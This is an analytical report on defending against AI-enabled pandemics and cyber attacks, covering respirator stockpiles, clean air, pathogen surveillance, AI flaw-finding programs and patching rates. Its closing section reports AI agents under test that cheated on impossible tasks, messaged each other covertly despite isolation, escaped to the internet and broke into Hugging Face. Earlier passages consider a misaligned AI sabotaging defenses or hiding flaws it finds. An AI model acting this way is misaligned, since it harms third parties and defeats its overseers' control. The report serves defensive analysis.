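The budget is also optimistic, at less than $17 per mask, which is below the essay's own price range. At the roughly $40 that one American seller charges, 30 million masks would cost $1.2 billion. Some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5, so a large buyer might get the price down, but it would have to check that the cheaper masks fit and filter as well. The typical recommended storage life is about five years, though according to the essay the masks can last more than ten. Replacing them every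 five years instead of every ten would double the yearly cost of keeping a stockpile.

### Cleaner air and far-ultraviolet light

Germs from an infected person build up in the air of a shared room until something removes them. Ventilation replaces the air, filters trap the germs, and ultraviolet light inactivates them. Engineers compare these methods in air changes per hour. One air change per hour means that enough clean air to fill the room enters every hour. A filter or lamp that removes germs just as fast provides one equivalent air change per hour.

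In a room where the air mixes well and conditions stay steady, the amount of germs in the air follows a simple rule:

germs in the air = germs released per hour ÷ air changes per hour

Patel and colleagues recommend enough equipment, such as portable air cleaners, to give every vital workplace 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour. Spending on this equipment achieves the most in badly ventilated buildings. In a room that starts with one air change per hour, it raises the total to 3.5 and cuts airborne germs by 71%, compared with 45% in a room that starts with three and rises to 5.5.

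Removing a given share of the germs doesn't always prevent the same share of infections. Patel and colleagues set their requirements with the standard Wells-Riley model, in which the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−dose), so a dose of 1 infects 63% of people. Cutting a dose of 0.1 fourfold lowers the chance of infection from 9.5% to 2.5%, almost a fourfold drop. Cutting a dose of 3 fourfold lowers it only from 95% to 53%. Clean air therefore helps least when people spend many hours in a small room with someone very infectious. It also does little for two people talking face to face.

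Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength than the ultraviolet light in ordinary germicidal lamps. It penetrates human skin much less, so the lamps could run while people are in the room. According to *The four pillars*, many buildings could adopt it without substantial retrofitting. It is hard to say how much the lamps would add in a real building, because that depends on how many there are and where they shine, and because estimates of the effects of clean air often combine them with filters and ventilation.

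For an emergency, the essay suggests triethylene glycol, a vapor that the natural gas industry uses. It appears to kill germs in the air and on surfaces and to be very safe to breathe, though the essay calls for more studies of its effectiveness and safety. American factories already make enough each year to continuously treat all the country's industrial floorspace and some homes.

*The four pillars* also discusses whether ordinary people could turn a house into a clean room with household materials. Insulation might serve as a filter, and a furnace fan could push air through it so that clean air leaks out and keeps dirty air from leaking in. The essay's goal is a guide that lets randomly chosen people retrofit a building within two weeks and cut germs from outside by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. It estimates that developing the guide would cost $5–10 million a year, excluding materials.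 Nobody has yet shown that the method works.

### Finding a pathogen nobody has seen before

Stockpiled masks protect no one until people know there is an outbreak. Doctors are likely to notice a pathogen that causes symptoms quickly, but HIV typically takes eight to ten years to cause severe illness, and it spread for decades before they discovered it in the 1980s. An airborne virus with a similar delay could infect most of the world before anyone noticed.

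The usual laboratory test, PCR, copies a genetic sequence that the laboratory has chosen in advance, so it can't find an unknown virus. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software then sorts the fragments and looks for sequences that are unfamiliar or quickly becoming more common. In principle, this can find any sufficiently common pathogen that has DNA or RNA.

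Nearly all the genetic material in sewage comes from harmless sources, so detecting a new virus requires sequencing a lot of it. Patel and colleagues propose sequencing 145 billion short fragments a day from aircraft wastewater at ten major international airports. If one fragment in a billion came from the new virus, the system would collect 145 of its fragments a day, while a system a thousand times smaller would usually collect none. They would also take nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers and read 16 million longer fragments a day, or about 1,600 per volunteer. Swabs contain less irrelevant material than sewage, and longer fragments are easier to identify.

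The warning time depends on how fast the outbreak grows. *The four pillars* considers infections that double every three days and aims for detection when 0.1% of people have caught the pathogen. If growth did not slow, about half the population would have caught it nine doublings, or 27 days, later. Detection at 1% would leave only 17 days. At this growth rate, each tenfold improvement in sensitivity adds about ten days, which is enough time to hand out existing masks but not to manufacture new ones.

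According to the essay, a first system of this kind could run by the end of 2027 for less than $100 million a year, and early pilots are under way. In exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), participants planning a response to an AI-enabled virus proposed better biological surveillance and early warning, among other capabilities.

### An 18-fold cut in transmission

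In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responds to a scenario in which an AI system kills most people with engineered diseases. He suggests that cleaner air could reduce transmission fourfold, that immediately alerting infected people that they need to quarantine could reduce it threefold, and that strengthening the immune defenses of the airways could reduce it by a factor of 1.5. Combined, these measures would reduce transmission by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20, which he says would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

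If the three effects multiply, together they cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). An outbreak shrinks when the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects, is below one. For measles in a population without immunity, it is about 15. An 18-fold cut would lower it to 0.83 and end the outbreak, but a tenfold cut would leave it at 1.5. Buterin's claim about measles therefore holds only in the upper half of his range.

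Buterin's three factors are rough guesses, and two of them would be hard to achieve. Cleaner air can reduce all transmission fourfold only if it reaches the places where at least three quarters of infections happen, including homes, restaurants and buses as well as offices, and that assumes it prevents every infection there. Isolation can reduce transmission threefold only if it prevents two thirds of the infections that people would otherwise cause. Buterin envisions tests that passively detect an infection within hours, which he says are still under development. People would also have to be able to afford to stay at home.

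The effects may also not multiply. People who isolate still share air with their families, and if they have no filters at home, neither isolation nor clean air elsewhere will prevent infections within the household. The combined reduction would then be smaller than 18-fold.

### Coverage matters more than strength

Buterin's calculation also assumes that everyone has the protection. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what happens when they don't. Suppose that a share *c* of people have their susceptibility cut 18-fold and the rest have no protection. A disease with a reproduction number of 3 then has a new reproduction number of

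3 × [(1 − c) + c/18]

At 50% coverage, each infected person infects an average of 1.58 others, so the outbreak continues. That average falls below one only when coverage exceeds about 71%. The table compares this case with a weaker defense and with a disease as contagious as measles.

| Share of people protected | Starts at 3, 18-fold cut | Starts at 3, tenfold cut | Starts at 15, 18-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
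| 0% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 15.0 |
| 25% | 2.29 | 2.33 | 11.5 |
| 50% | 1.58 | 1.65 | 7.9 |
| 75% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.8 |

Strengthening the defense from a tenfold to an 18-fold cut barely matters in the first two cases. It lowers the necessary coverage from 74% to 71%, and even perfect protection would have to reach 67% of people. For measles, coverage with the 18-fold cut would have to reach nearly 99%. A government with a fixed budget would usually do better to give more people decent protection than to improve it for those who already have it.

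The model assumes random mixing, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. But people without protection often live and work together. In a neighborhood where nobody has clean air and people mostly meet their neighbors, the reproduction number stays close to 3, however well protected the rest of the country is. The 71% threshold is therefore too optimistic if unprotected people cluster. Clean air also protects people only while they are in buildings that have it, so the same person may be protected at work and unprotected at home.

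The respirator stockpile is far too small to reach these thresholds. Even 45 million vital workers are only about 13% of Americans, and protecting them alone would lower a reproduction number of 3 to about 2.6. The stockpile is meant to keep power and water running while everyone else stays at home. Ending the outbreak would take much wider protection, long isolation, or a vaccine.

### The RAND and Belfer strategies

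Two American strategies published on August 18, 2026 combine these measures with others meant to prevent an attack. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, 2026) recommends nine measures. It is designed for events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with the lead author, Steph Guerra. COVID-19 caused about 7 million confirmed deaths, so an event of that scale would cause about 70 million or more.

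The table groups the nine measures and considers what would remain if the leading AI developer refused to take part.

| Purpose | Measures | Without the leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Large gap, since its models would be unrestricted |
| Screen customers and products that could go into a weapon | 1 | Still possible |
| Deter attacks through early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | 3 | Still possible |
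| Monitor AI use for signs of misuse and share warnings | 2 | Large gap, since its users would be invisible |

Guerra says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that safeguards in AI models might stop a lone actor but would not, by themselves, slow a sophisticated state with a weapons program. Early detection and attribution might slow such a state, because it has more to lose if it expects others to identify it. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that the report treats even public health preparedness as a form of deterrence.

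Monitoring is meant to catch attackers who get around the barriers. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, in Homeland Security Newswire, summarizes a report that proposes pooling warning signs from AI developers, DNA companies and other suppliers. If a reckless developer withheld its user records, the pool would lose one of its most useful sources.

The second strategy comes from Harvard's Belfer Center. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that two traditional kinds of deterrence, denying attackers the means and threatening to punish them, are increasingly insufficient as more people gain the ability to make biological weapons. The strategy aims to make attackers doubt that an attack would succeed, spread or gain them anything. Its layers of defense run from prevention, detection and attribution to readiness, response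 and long-term resilience.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want laws that specify how much of the country a national pathogen monitoring system must cover and how quickly it must detect a threat. The system would combine wastewater testing with metagenomic sequencing. A trust fund would pay for it over several years and release emergency money automatically, so that the system would not shrink when public interest in pandemics faded. They also want the capacity to supply protective equipment, tests and treatments quickly, and a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on, modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which American airlines make aircraft available to the military in an emergency.

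According to both strategies, no layer of defense is enough alone. RAND concentrates on the steps an attacker takes before an attack, while Sherwood-Randall and colleagues devote more of their plan to what happens after a release. If the leading developer will not cooperate, focusing on the period after a release is safer, because attackers would take several of the earlier steps using that developer's models.

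### When an AI system made the pathogen

None of the tricks a misaligned AI system could use to evade DNA screening would help a virus get through a filter. The evidence for respirators and clean air therefore applies to attacks by such a system much better than the evidence for screening does.

Some of the deterrence also applies to AI systems. Even a system that does not fear punishment has a reason not to start an attack that will probably fail and expose it. Buterin argues that a high probability of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already held a powerful position. This assumes that the system weighs risks that way and can't wait until the defenses weaken.

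A capable designer would also look for pathogens that get around masks and clean air. Patel and colleagues consider one that multiplies and persists in the environment, so avoiding infected people is not enough. Their defenses against it are sealed suits and shelters that keep filtered air at higher pressure than the air outside. These are much less ready than respirators, and Patel and colleagues recommend building prototypes and answering basic questions about how well they work.

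Mirror bacteria are the most extreme example. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules of life, so immune systems might fail to recognize them and most medicines might not work against them. *The four pillars* is less confident that a protection factor of 100 would be enough for people exposed to them while working outdoors, and RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) concludes that the only reliable defense is to prevent anyone from creating them. Shelters might keep some people alive, but they would not save the crops and ecosystems outside. Buterin says his arguments about biological attack do not cover mirror life.

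Even for ordinary airborne viruses, deployment is slow. An April workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concluded that the technologies for a strong biological defense are now largely available, but that the United States has not combined them into a layered system. RAND warns that some of its nine measures will take years to build and test, and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. Guerra told Axios in August that most dangerous thresholds in AI and biology had not yet been crossed, which leaves some time to build defenses.

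The defenses also differ in how vulnerable they are to hacking. Stockpiled masks can't be hacked, but a misaligned AI could hack the sequencing machines, the databases that hold their results or the software that decides whether to raise an alarm. A network that showed no danger because an intruder had deleted the evidence would be worse than one that everyone knew was broken. Buterin says his argument holds only if the AI can't disable everyone's defenses at once. Independent laboratories that test the same samples on separate systems would make that harder. Filters and lamps with manual switches would also help, since an intruder can turn off equipment that depends on a building's network.

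Finally, an AI system that finds a biological attack too difficult could attack in another way. Buterin mentions mosquito-sized killer drones as a threat that his biological defenses would not stop. A more familiar method is to attack the software that runs hospitals, power stations and water plants. Workers there could lose control of the equipment even if they had good masks.

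## Finding and repairing software flaws before attackers use them

The software that runs hospitals, power stations and water plants contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to steal data or take control. Some are still undiscovered, and others have had a published fix for months that the operator hasn't installed. In 2026 AI models became far better at finding new flaws, and the companies that built the strongest models gave some defenders early access. Software gets safer only if people also repair the flaws the models find, and repairs have gone much more slowly than discovery.

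### From discovery to installation

A recent flaw in Java, a platform that runs many business servers, illustrates the steps. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains how the flaw, nicknamed Java4Shell, works. When a routine for decoding text receives a certain kind of malformed input, it writes 64 bytes where it should write at most two, and so overwrites whatever is next to them in memory. A flaw like this goes through five stages:

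1. Discovery. A person or an AI model notices that the program can misbehave.
2. Verification. Someone reproduces the problem, checks that it is new and judges how much damage it could do. The security firm Calif showed that an attacker could use Java4Shell to run code on a server, even though the attacker can't choose which bytes the routine writes.
3. Private reporting. The finder tells the maintainers, the people who look after the software. Under the convention that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.
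4. Patching. The maintainers write, test and release a correction. Java4Shell leaked before the planned date, so Calif went public on November 17, and Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes that afternoon.
5. Installation. Everyone who uses the software has to install the fix. For Java4Shell, that means replacing Java everywhere it runs, including inside every container image, a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs. The scanners that companies use to find vulnerable libraries don't detect this flaw.

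AI speeds up discovery the most. The security firm Trail of Bits used OpenAI's models to build a fuzzing lab, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which ones break it. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), building the lab took less than a day, and the firm estimates that it would ordinarily take at least several weeks. AI can also help verify a flaw by writing a small program that triggers it, and can draft a patch in minutes.

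Maintainers still have to decide whether a finding matters and whether the patch is safe, and there are few of them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects. In 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they need time to write patches.

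Installation is slow partly because updates can break things. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes how Microsoft's April 2026 update could make the servers that manage a network's logins restart repeatedly. Administrators therefore have good reason to test an update before they install it. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). This gets patches to customers faster, but the customers then have to do the testing.

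Waiting to install a patch has become more dangerous because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack anyone still running the old one. Google found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security.

### What the defensive programs have fixed

Three American programs have tested AI at scale on finding and repairing software flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not yet release to the public. OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which includes a scanning tool called Codex Security and a project for open-source software called Patch the Planet.

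| Program | Flaws found | Flaws confirmed | Flaws patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | 54 of 63 | 54 | 43 |
| AI Cyber Challenge, real flaws | 18 | 18 | 11 |
| Glasswing, open-source software (November 2026) | 37,966 candidates | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | 629 |
| Glasswing, partners' own software (May 2026) | Over 10,000 rated high or critical | Not given | Not given |
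| Daybreak, Codex Security (June 2026) | Not given | Not given | Over 70,000 marked by people, over 500,000 judged automatically |
| Daybreak, Patch the Planet (June 2026) | Hundreds | Not given | Dozens |

The DARPA contest has the clearest results, because the organisers planted most of the flaws and knew the right answers. Seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, at about $152 per task. CyberScoop reports that, among the real flaws that the organisers had not planted, the systems patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C, the older language in which much basic software is written. The teams released their tools for free, and people still use them. One tool has since found 62 more flaws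 in 26 projects, according to daily.dev's summary of a post by the Open Source Security Foundation.

Anthropic's Glasswing project has found possible flaws in open-source software far faster than people have reviewed or patched them. According to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), outside security firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates by November 2. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, including 3,225 without an independent check. Maintainers had patched 629, or 12% of those reported. If all these patches came in the seven months since the project began, maintainers fixed about 90 a month, and the remaining 4,458 would take about four years at that pace. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since many of the reports are recent and some do not describe real flaws. However, the dashboard counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, whether or not anyone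 has installed it.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is much more critical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he found only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. His count is probably lower than Anthropic's because the ledger reveals the details of a flaw only after its disclosure period ends. That delay does not as easily explain the slow growth in fixes. VulnCheck reported that he had counted 202 in September, so the ledger had since gained 15 fixes and 4,613 findings.

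The two also disagree about how many of the findings matter. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file transfer tool cURL, analyzed 34 of the reports he received through Glasswing, each of which took him time, and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities. cURL is only one project, and contestants in DARPA's challenge had already searched it with AI, so the easy flaws may have been gone.

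Companies that scan their own code have patched flaws much faster than open-source maintainers. In three weeks, customers of a commercial Anthropic tool used a weaker, publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched through Glasswing by November. These companies could fix their own code without waiting for volunteers. Daybreak's very large totals also come from companies like these, but OpenAI does not break the totals down by severity, and most flaws were counted as fixed based on automated checks.

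Patch the Planet tries to reduce the volunteers' work by having engineers at Trail of Bits check every finding and help write the patches. Daybreak has kept finding serious flaws since the June figures. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports over 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system. OpenAI was still helping to fix them in August.

Coordinating a single repair can also take a long time. In October, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* described two months of work on two critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. Calif had found one of them with an OpenAI model, and the security company Wiz had independently found both. Details leaked before the agreed date, so PHP had to release its fixes early.

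### How fast attackers are gaining

Britain's AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In December 2025, before Mythos Preview, it estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. If the doubling time fell to four months, the length would grow eightfold in a year.

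AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One of these attacks takes 32 steps. According to Anthropic's May update on Glasswing, AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks. Small gains in reliability make a large difference in long attacks. If each step is independent and the attacker gets one try at each, a model with a 95% chance of success at each step has about a 19% chance of finishing all 32, while a model with a 99% chance at each step has about a 72% chance. But a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one, where staff can notice the attacker and respond.

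These abilities do not stay with the leading companies for long. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind, and CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says that, by most assessments, China already has comparable models or will within a year.

So far, attackers have not used most of the new flaws. The number of known vulnerabilities has risen sharply, but Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) in August that the number attackers exploit was not growing each year. By November, people had registered about 95,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Hackaday, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA had listed only around 200 of them, or 0.2%, as known to be exploited. A hospital with a small technical staff can therefore remove much of its risk by fixing those first.

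There are two reasons not to rely too much on this. First, the list contains only attacks that someone has noticed. Help Net Security reports that suspected Chinese spies used a flaw in VMware vCenter, which manages virtual servers, for more than two months before the software's maker released a fix. Second, the low number may reflect how much skill and time an attack used to take. If AI reduces both, attackers may start exploiting flaws that were not worth the effort before.

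### What a five-month head start is worth

Suppose a careful developer shares a new model with defenders, and attackers get an equally good one five months later. By then, 60% of the vulnerable systems have the necessary patches, so attackers can still get into the other 40%.

If defenders keep patching at the same proportional rate, the share of systems still exposed falls by 60% every five months, so after *t* months of patching it is 0.4^(t/5). But some equipment may never get a patch. The table shows both cases with illustrative figures. In the second case, 20% of systems can't be patched, and defenders patch the rest quickly enough to reach the same 60% of all systems after five months.

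| Months since attackers got the capability | All patchable, 5-month head start | All patchable, no head start | 20% unpatchable, 5-month head start | 20% unpatchable, no head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 16% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| 10 | 6% | 16% | 21% | 25% |

Without a head start, every system is exposed on the first day, and 40% are still exposed after five months of possible attacks. If all systems can eventually be patched, the head start removes 60% of the total exposure over time. If a fifth of the equipment cannot be patched, the head start matters less after ten months, because most of the remaining risk comes from that equipment.

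People patch faster in an emergency, as the same-day fix for Java4Shell shows, so the pace would not be this steady, and defenders without a head start might do somewhat better than in the table. The next model may also find flaws that the first one missed. If the length of hacking task that models can do doubles every eight months, it grows by about half during a five-month head start.

Patching 60% of systems also protects any single organisation less than it might seem. If a network has ten systems, each with an independent 40% chance of being exposed, the chance that attackers have at least one way in is 99.4%. Lowering that to 50% would require patching about 93% of systems. In practice the chances aren't independent, since careful organisations tend to patch everything and careless ones very little, but a careful organisation may still depend on a careless supplier.

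### Repairs that last

Patching removes one flaw at a time. Other methods can rule out a whole type of flaw, or limit what an attacker gains by exploiting a single flaw.

A memory-safe language prevents programs from reading or writing memory they should not touch. In C, a programmer who misjudges the length of a piece of data can overwrite whatever comes after it. Rust, a newer language, checks most uses of memory before the program runs, and stops the program if it tries to go past the end of a list. About 70% of the registered vulnerabilities that Anthropic's dashboard lists by type are memory errors. The share among all flaws may be lower, because Claude looks partly for crashes, which memory errors often cause.

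Rewriting old software is expensive because the new version has to reproduce everything that users depend on. In July 2026 the developers of Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, ported it from Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, to Rust. The port shows that an active project can change languages while people rely on it, but it is weaker evidence about the cost of rewriting a thirty-year-old pump controller's software, which may have no tests and no remaining developer who understands it. A fast port can also leave many sections marked "unsafe", where Rust doesn't enforce all its rules, so the speed of a port is a poor measure of how much safer the result is. Bun also relies on a JavaScript engine written in C++, where memory errors can still occur.

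Java4Shell shows the same limit. Java is a memory-safe language, but the flaw was in the hand-tuned machine code beneath it that speeds up common operations. No language prevents mistakes in a program's logic, either. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine.

Formal verification can rule out some logical mistakes too. Programmers specify exactly what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the code always does it. Testing Java's decoder could show that it handled a million inputs correctly, while a proof could show that it never writes past the end of its allotted memory for any input. But the proof covers only what the programmers thought to write down, and it assumes that the hardware works as described. Writing a full specification for a large existing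 program is hard, so verification makes the most sense for small, critical components, such as the code that checks certificates. Trail of Bits has used a less demanding method, in which AI turns the written specifications of open-source projects into automatic tests. These tests exposed notable differences between the specifications and what the software does, but they can't prove that no others remain.

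Isolation is meant to keep an attacker who exploits a remaining flaw from reaching anything important. A water company can put its pumps on a separate network from its office computers, with a one-way link that sends out readings but accepts no commands. Web browsers isolate code within a single computer by running each page's code in a sandbox. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber model found a serious flaw in Chrome that would have let an attacker run code, but only inside that sandbox. The model also found the second flaw needed to escape one layer of the sandbox. Isolation therefore adds steps to an attack and makes it less likely to work, but a capable model can sometimes find every flaw the attack requires.

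Isolation also makes a system harder to maintain, because engineers have to visit in person or carry updates in by hand. It may still be the best choice for equipment that nobody can patch. A company can often isolate such equipment in months, while replacing it could take decades.

### Whether AI favors defenders in the long run

Optimists argue that defenders can search their software for flaws before attackers see it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. OpenAI's researchers found three exploitable flaws in Chrome that Google fixed within days of introducing them. Mozilla also fixed a flaw that an OpenAI model had found two days before a hacking contest, and five of the six teams that had registered to attack Firefox withdrew. If developers check all new code this way, attackers will have fewer flaws to find.

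It also helps defenders that different searchers often find the same flaws, because a defender who fixes a flaw then has a good chance of removing one that an attacker would have used. The team behind OpenSSH, which lets administrators log in to servers remotely, has seen several cases in which AI found a flaw and another researcher later discovered it independently. But an attacker may also find the same flaw before the fix is ready. The OpenSSH team has decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

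Against this, defenders have to install far more fixes than before. A simple relationship from the study of queues gives the number of known flaws waiting for repair, once the flow is steady:

open flaws = flaws found per month × average months until installation

Microsoft fixed around 100 flaws a month in 2025 and nearly 1,100 in November 2026. If a customer who uses all the affected products takes a month to install the fixes, their average number of unpatched flaws rises from 100 to 1,100. To get back to 100, they would have to install each month's fixes within about three days. In November, CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix an OpenSSH flaw that attackers were using. The comparison exaggerates the work, since one Microsoft update can contain hundreds of fixes and attackers will never use most of the flaws. But few small organisations can test and install updates in three days.

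Old equipment is a bigger obstacle, because faster patching doesn't help a device that its maker no longer supports. In November, SonicWall told customers to replace an older generation of its firewalls immediately. Some connected devices stay in use for 20 years. CSIS says that small businesses and local utilities, with their old industrial control systems, need outside money and expertise. It also warns that attackers may outpace defenders during the transition, and cites experts who say that AI introduces new flaws in more than 10% of the code it writes. If so, AI may keep adding flaws while it removes old ones.

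Anthropic shares part of this worry. It expects AI to make software far safer eventually but considers the present period risky, because people find flaws faster than they patch them. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell security tools, so their long-run optimism is partly a sales argument, but the Firefox and Chrome results support it for software that has a well-funded developer and updates itself. There is much less evidence that it applies to systems like those in a municipal water plant. The gap between the two will most likely widen as browsers and cloud services get safer and attackers turn to systems that are still vulnerable.

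### When the leading developer won't help

All three programs depended on cooperation from AI companies. Even DARPA's contest used models and credits from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A reckless developer would not give defenders the five-month head start.

A reckless developer would also let anyone use a model with few restrictions on hacking, like OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only approved defenders can use now. OpenAI gave several models a set of advanced hacking requests, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95% of them, while the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with 1.5%. The gap shows how much the restrictions block, though the figures measure how often the models complied, not how often the hacking worked.

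Defenders would then have two poor options. The first is to use a weaker model from a more careful company. In Firefox, Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws as Mozilla had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two months before Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough, because the code and the effort may have differed. But if the gap is close to that large, a defender with the second-best model would miss many flaws that attackers with the best model could find. A weaker model still helps against attackers who rely on known flaws, and it can write and install patches faster.

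The other option is to use the reckless developer's own tools. A company that did so might have to hand over its source code and a list of its unrepaired flaws. The developer could lose or sell that information. Its tool might also fail to report some flaws or write patches that create new ones. Even a reputable company can distribute a harmful tool by accident. In November someone inserted a program that steals passwords and other credentials into two releases of Microsoft's official software for building AI agents.

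Defenders can reduce how much they need to trust the developer's model. If the developer publishes it, they can run it on a computer with no outside connection. They can also compare its findings with a rival model's and have engineers review every patch. Formal verification is particularly useful because a small, separate program can check a mathematical proof no matter who wrote it. An untrusted model could write both the code and the proof, and defenders would need to trust only the checker and the statement of what the code should do.

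Anthropic's ledger offers more limited assurance. For each flaw it reports or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the flaw's details. When it later reveals the details, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody changed them. The ledger does not show that Anthropic reported everything it found, and a reckless developer would have no reason to keep one.

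Ordinary measures would still help a lot against human attackers. Most criminals want money and will move on to an easier target, so an organisation that quickly fixes the flaws on CISA's list and requires a second proof of identity at login avoids many of them. It is less clear how well patching works against a misaligned AI system, which could keep searching for a component that nobody had checked. If defenders also used that system to find flaws, it could leave the most useful ones unreported. Separate flaw-finding tools, mathematical proofs about code, and isolation of systems would help more than faster patching alone, because none of them requires defenders to know every flaw in advance. The problem is already real. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities.

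## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

From July 11 to July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating without permission and that about 700 of these joined the attack. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorization.

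Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out before it knew whose they were. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own test until July 20. Until then, Hugging Face was in much the same position as the victim of a reckless developer, since nobody at OpenAI would warn it or stop the agents. The attack is therefore a fairly direct test of which defenses work without the developer's help.

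### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, each agent must attack a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a code, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran in a closed environment, without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

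Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Agents that made no progress looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared service and sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among those no model had solved. One agent handed out work to hundreds of others.

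Some agents had reached the internet by July 8, and on July 11 they got into Hugging Face. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of the company's computers. They took login credentials and private source code. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to hacking tests.

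### Who noticed, and what limited the damage

Hugging Face's monitoring software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a connection between several alerts revealed the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to the police. On July 16 the company disclosed the attack publicly and advised its users to replace their access tokens. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) confirms that Hugging Face contained the breach before OpenAI got in touch about it.

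A commentary in CyberScoop argues that this worked too late, because the agents had already read private data and stolen keys. The agents spread through the network over a weekend, and a response that waits until Monday morning is too slow against an attacker that needs 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that its weekend response had been slower.

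The damage also stayed small for two reasons outside Hugging Face's control. The first is that the agents pursued little besides the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An intruder intent on harm could have done a lot more with the same access.

The second is that many of the agents stopped. Wijk and colleagues found that a large fraction of two batches cut off early on July 12, but don't know why. The attack wound down after that, so it is hard to say how much Hugging Face's response helped to end it. If OpenAI had let the agents run for another week, Hugging Face might have had to shut them out several times.

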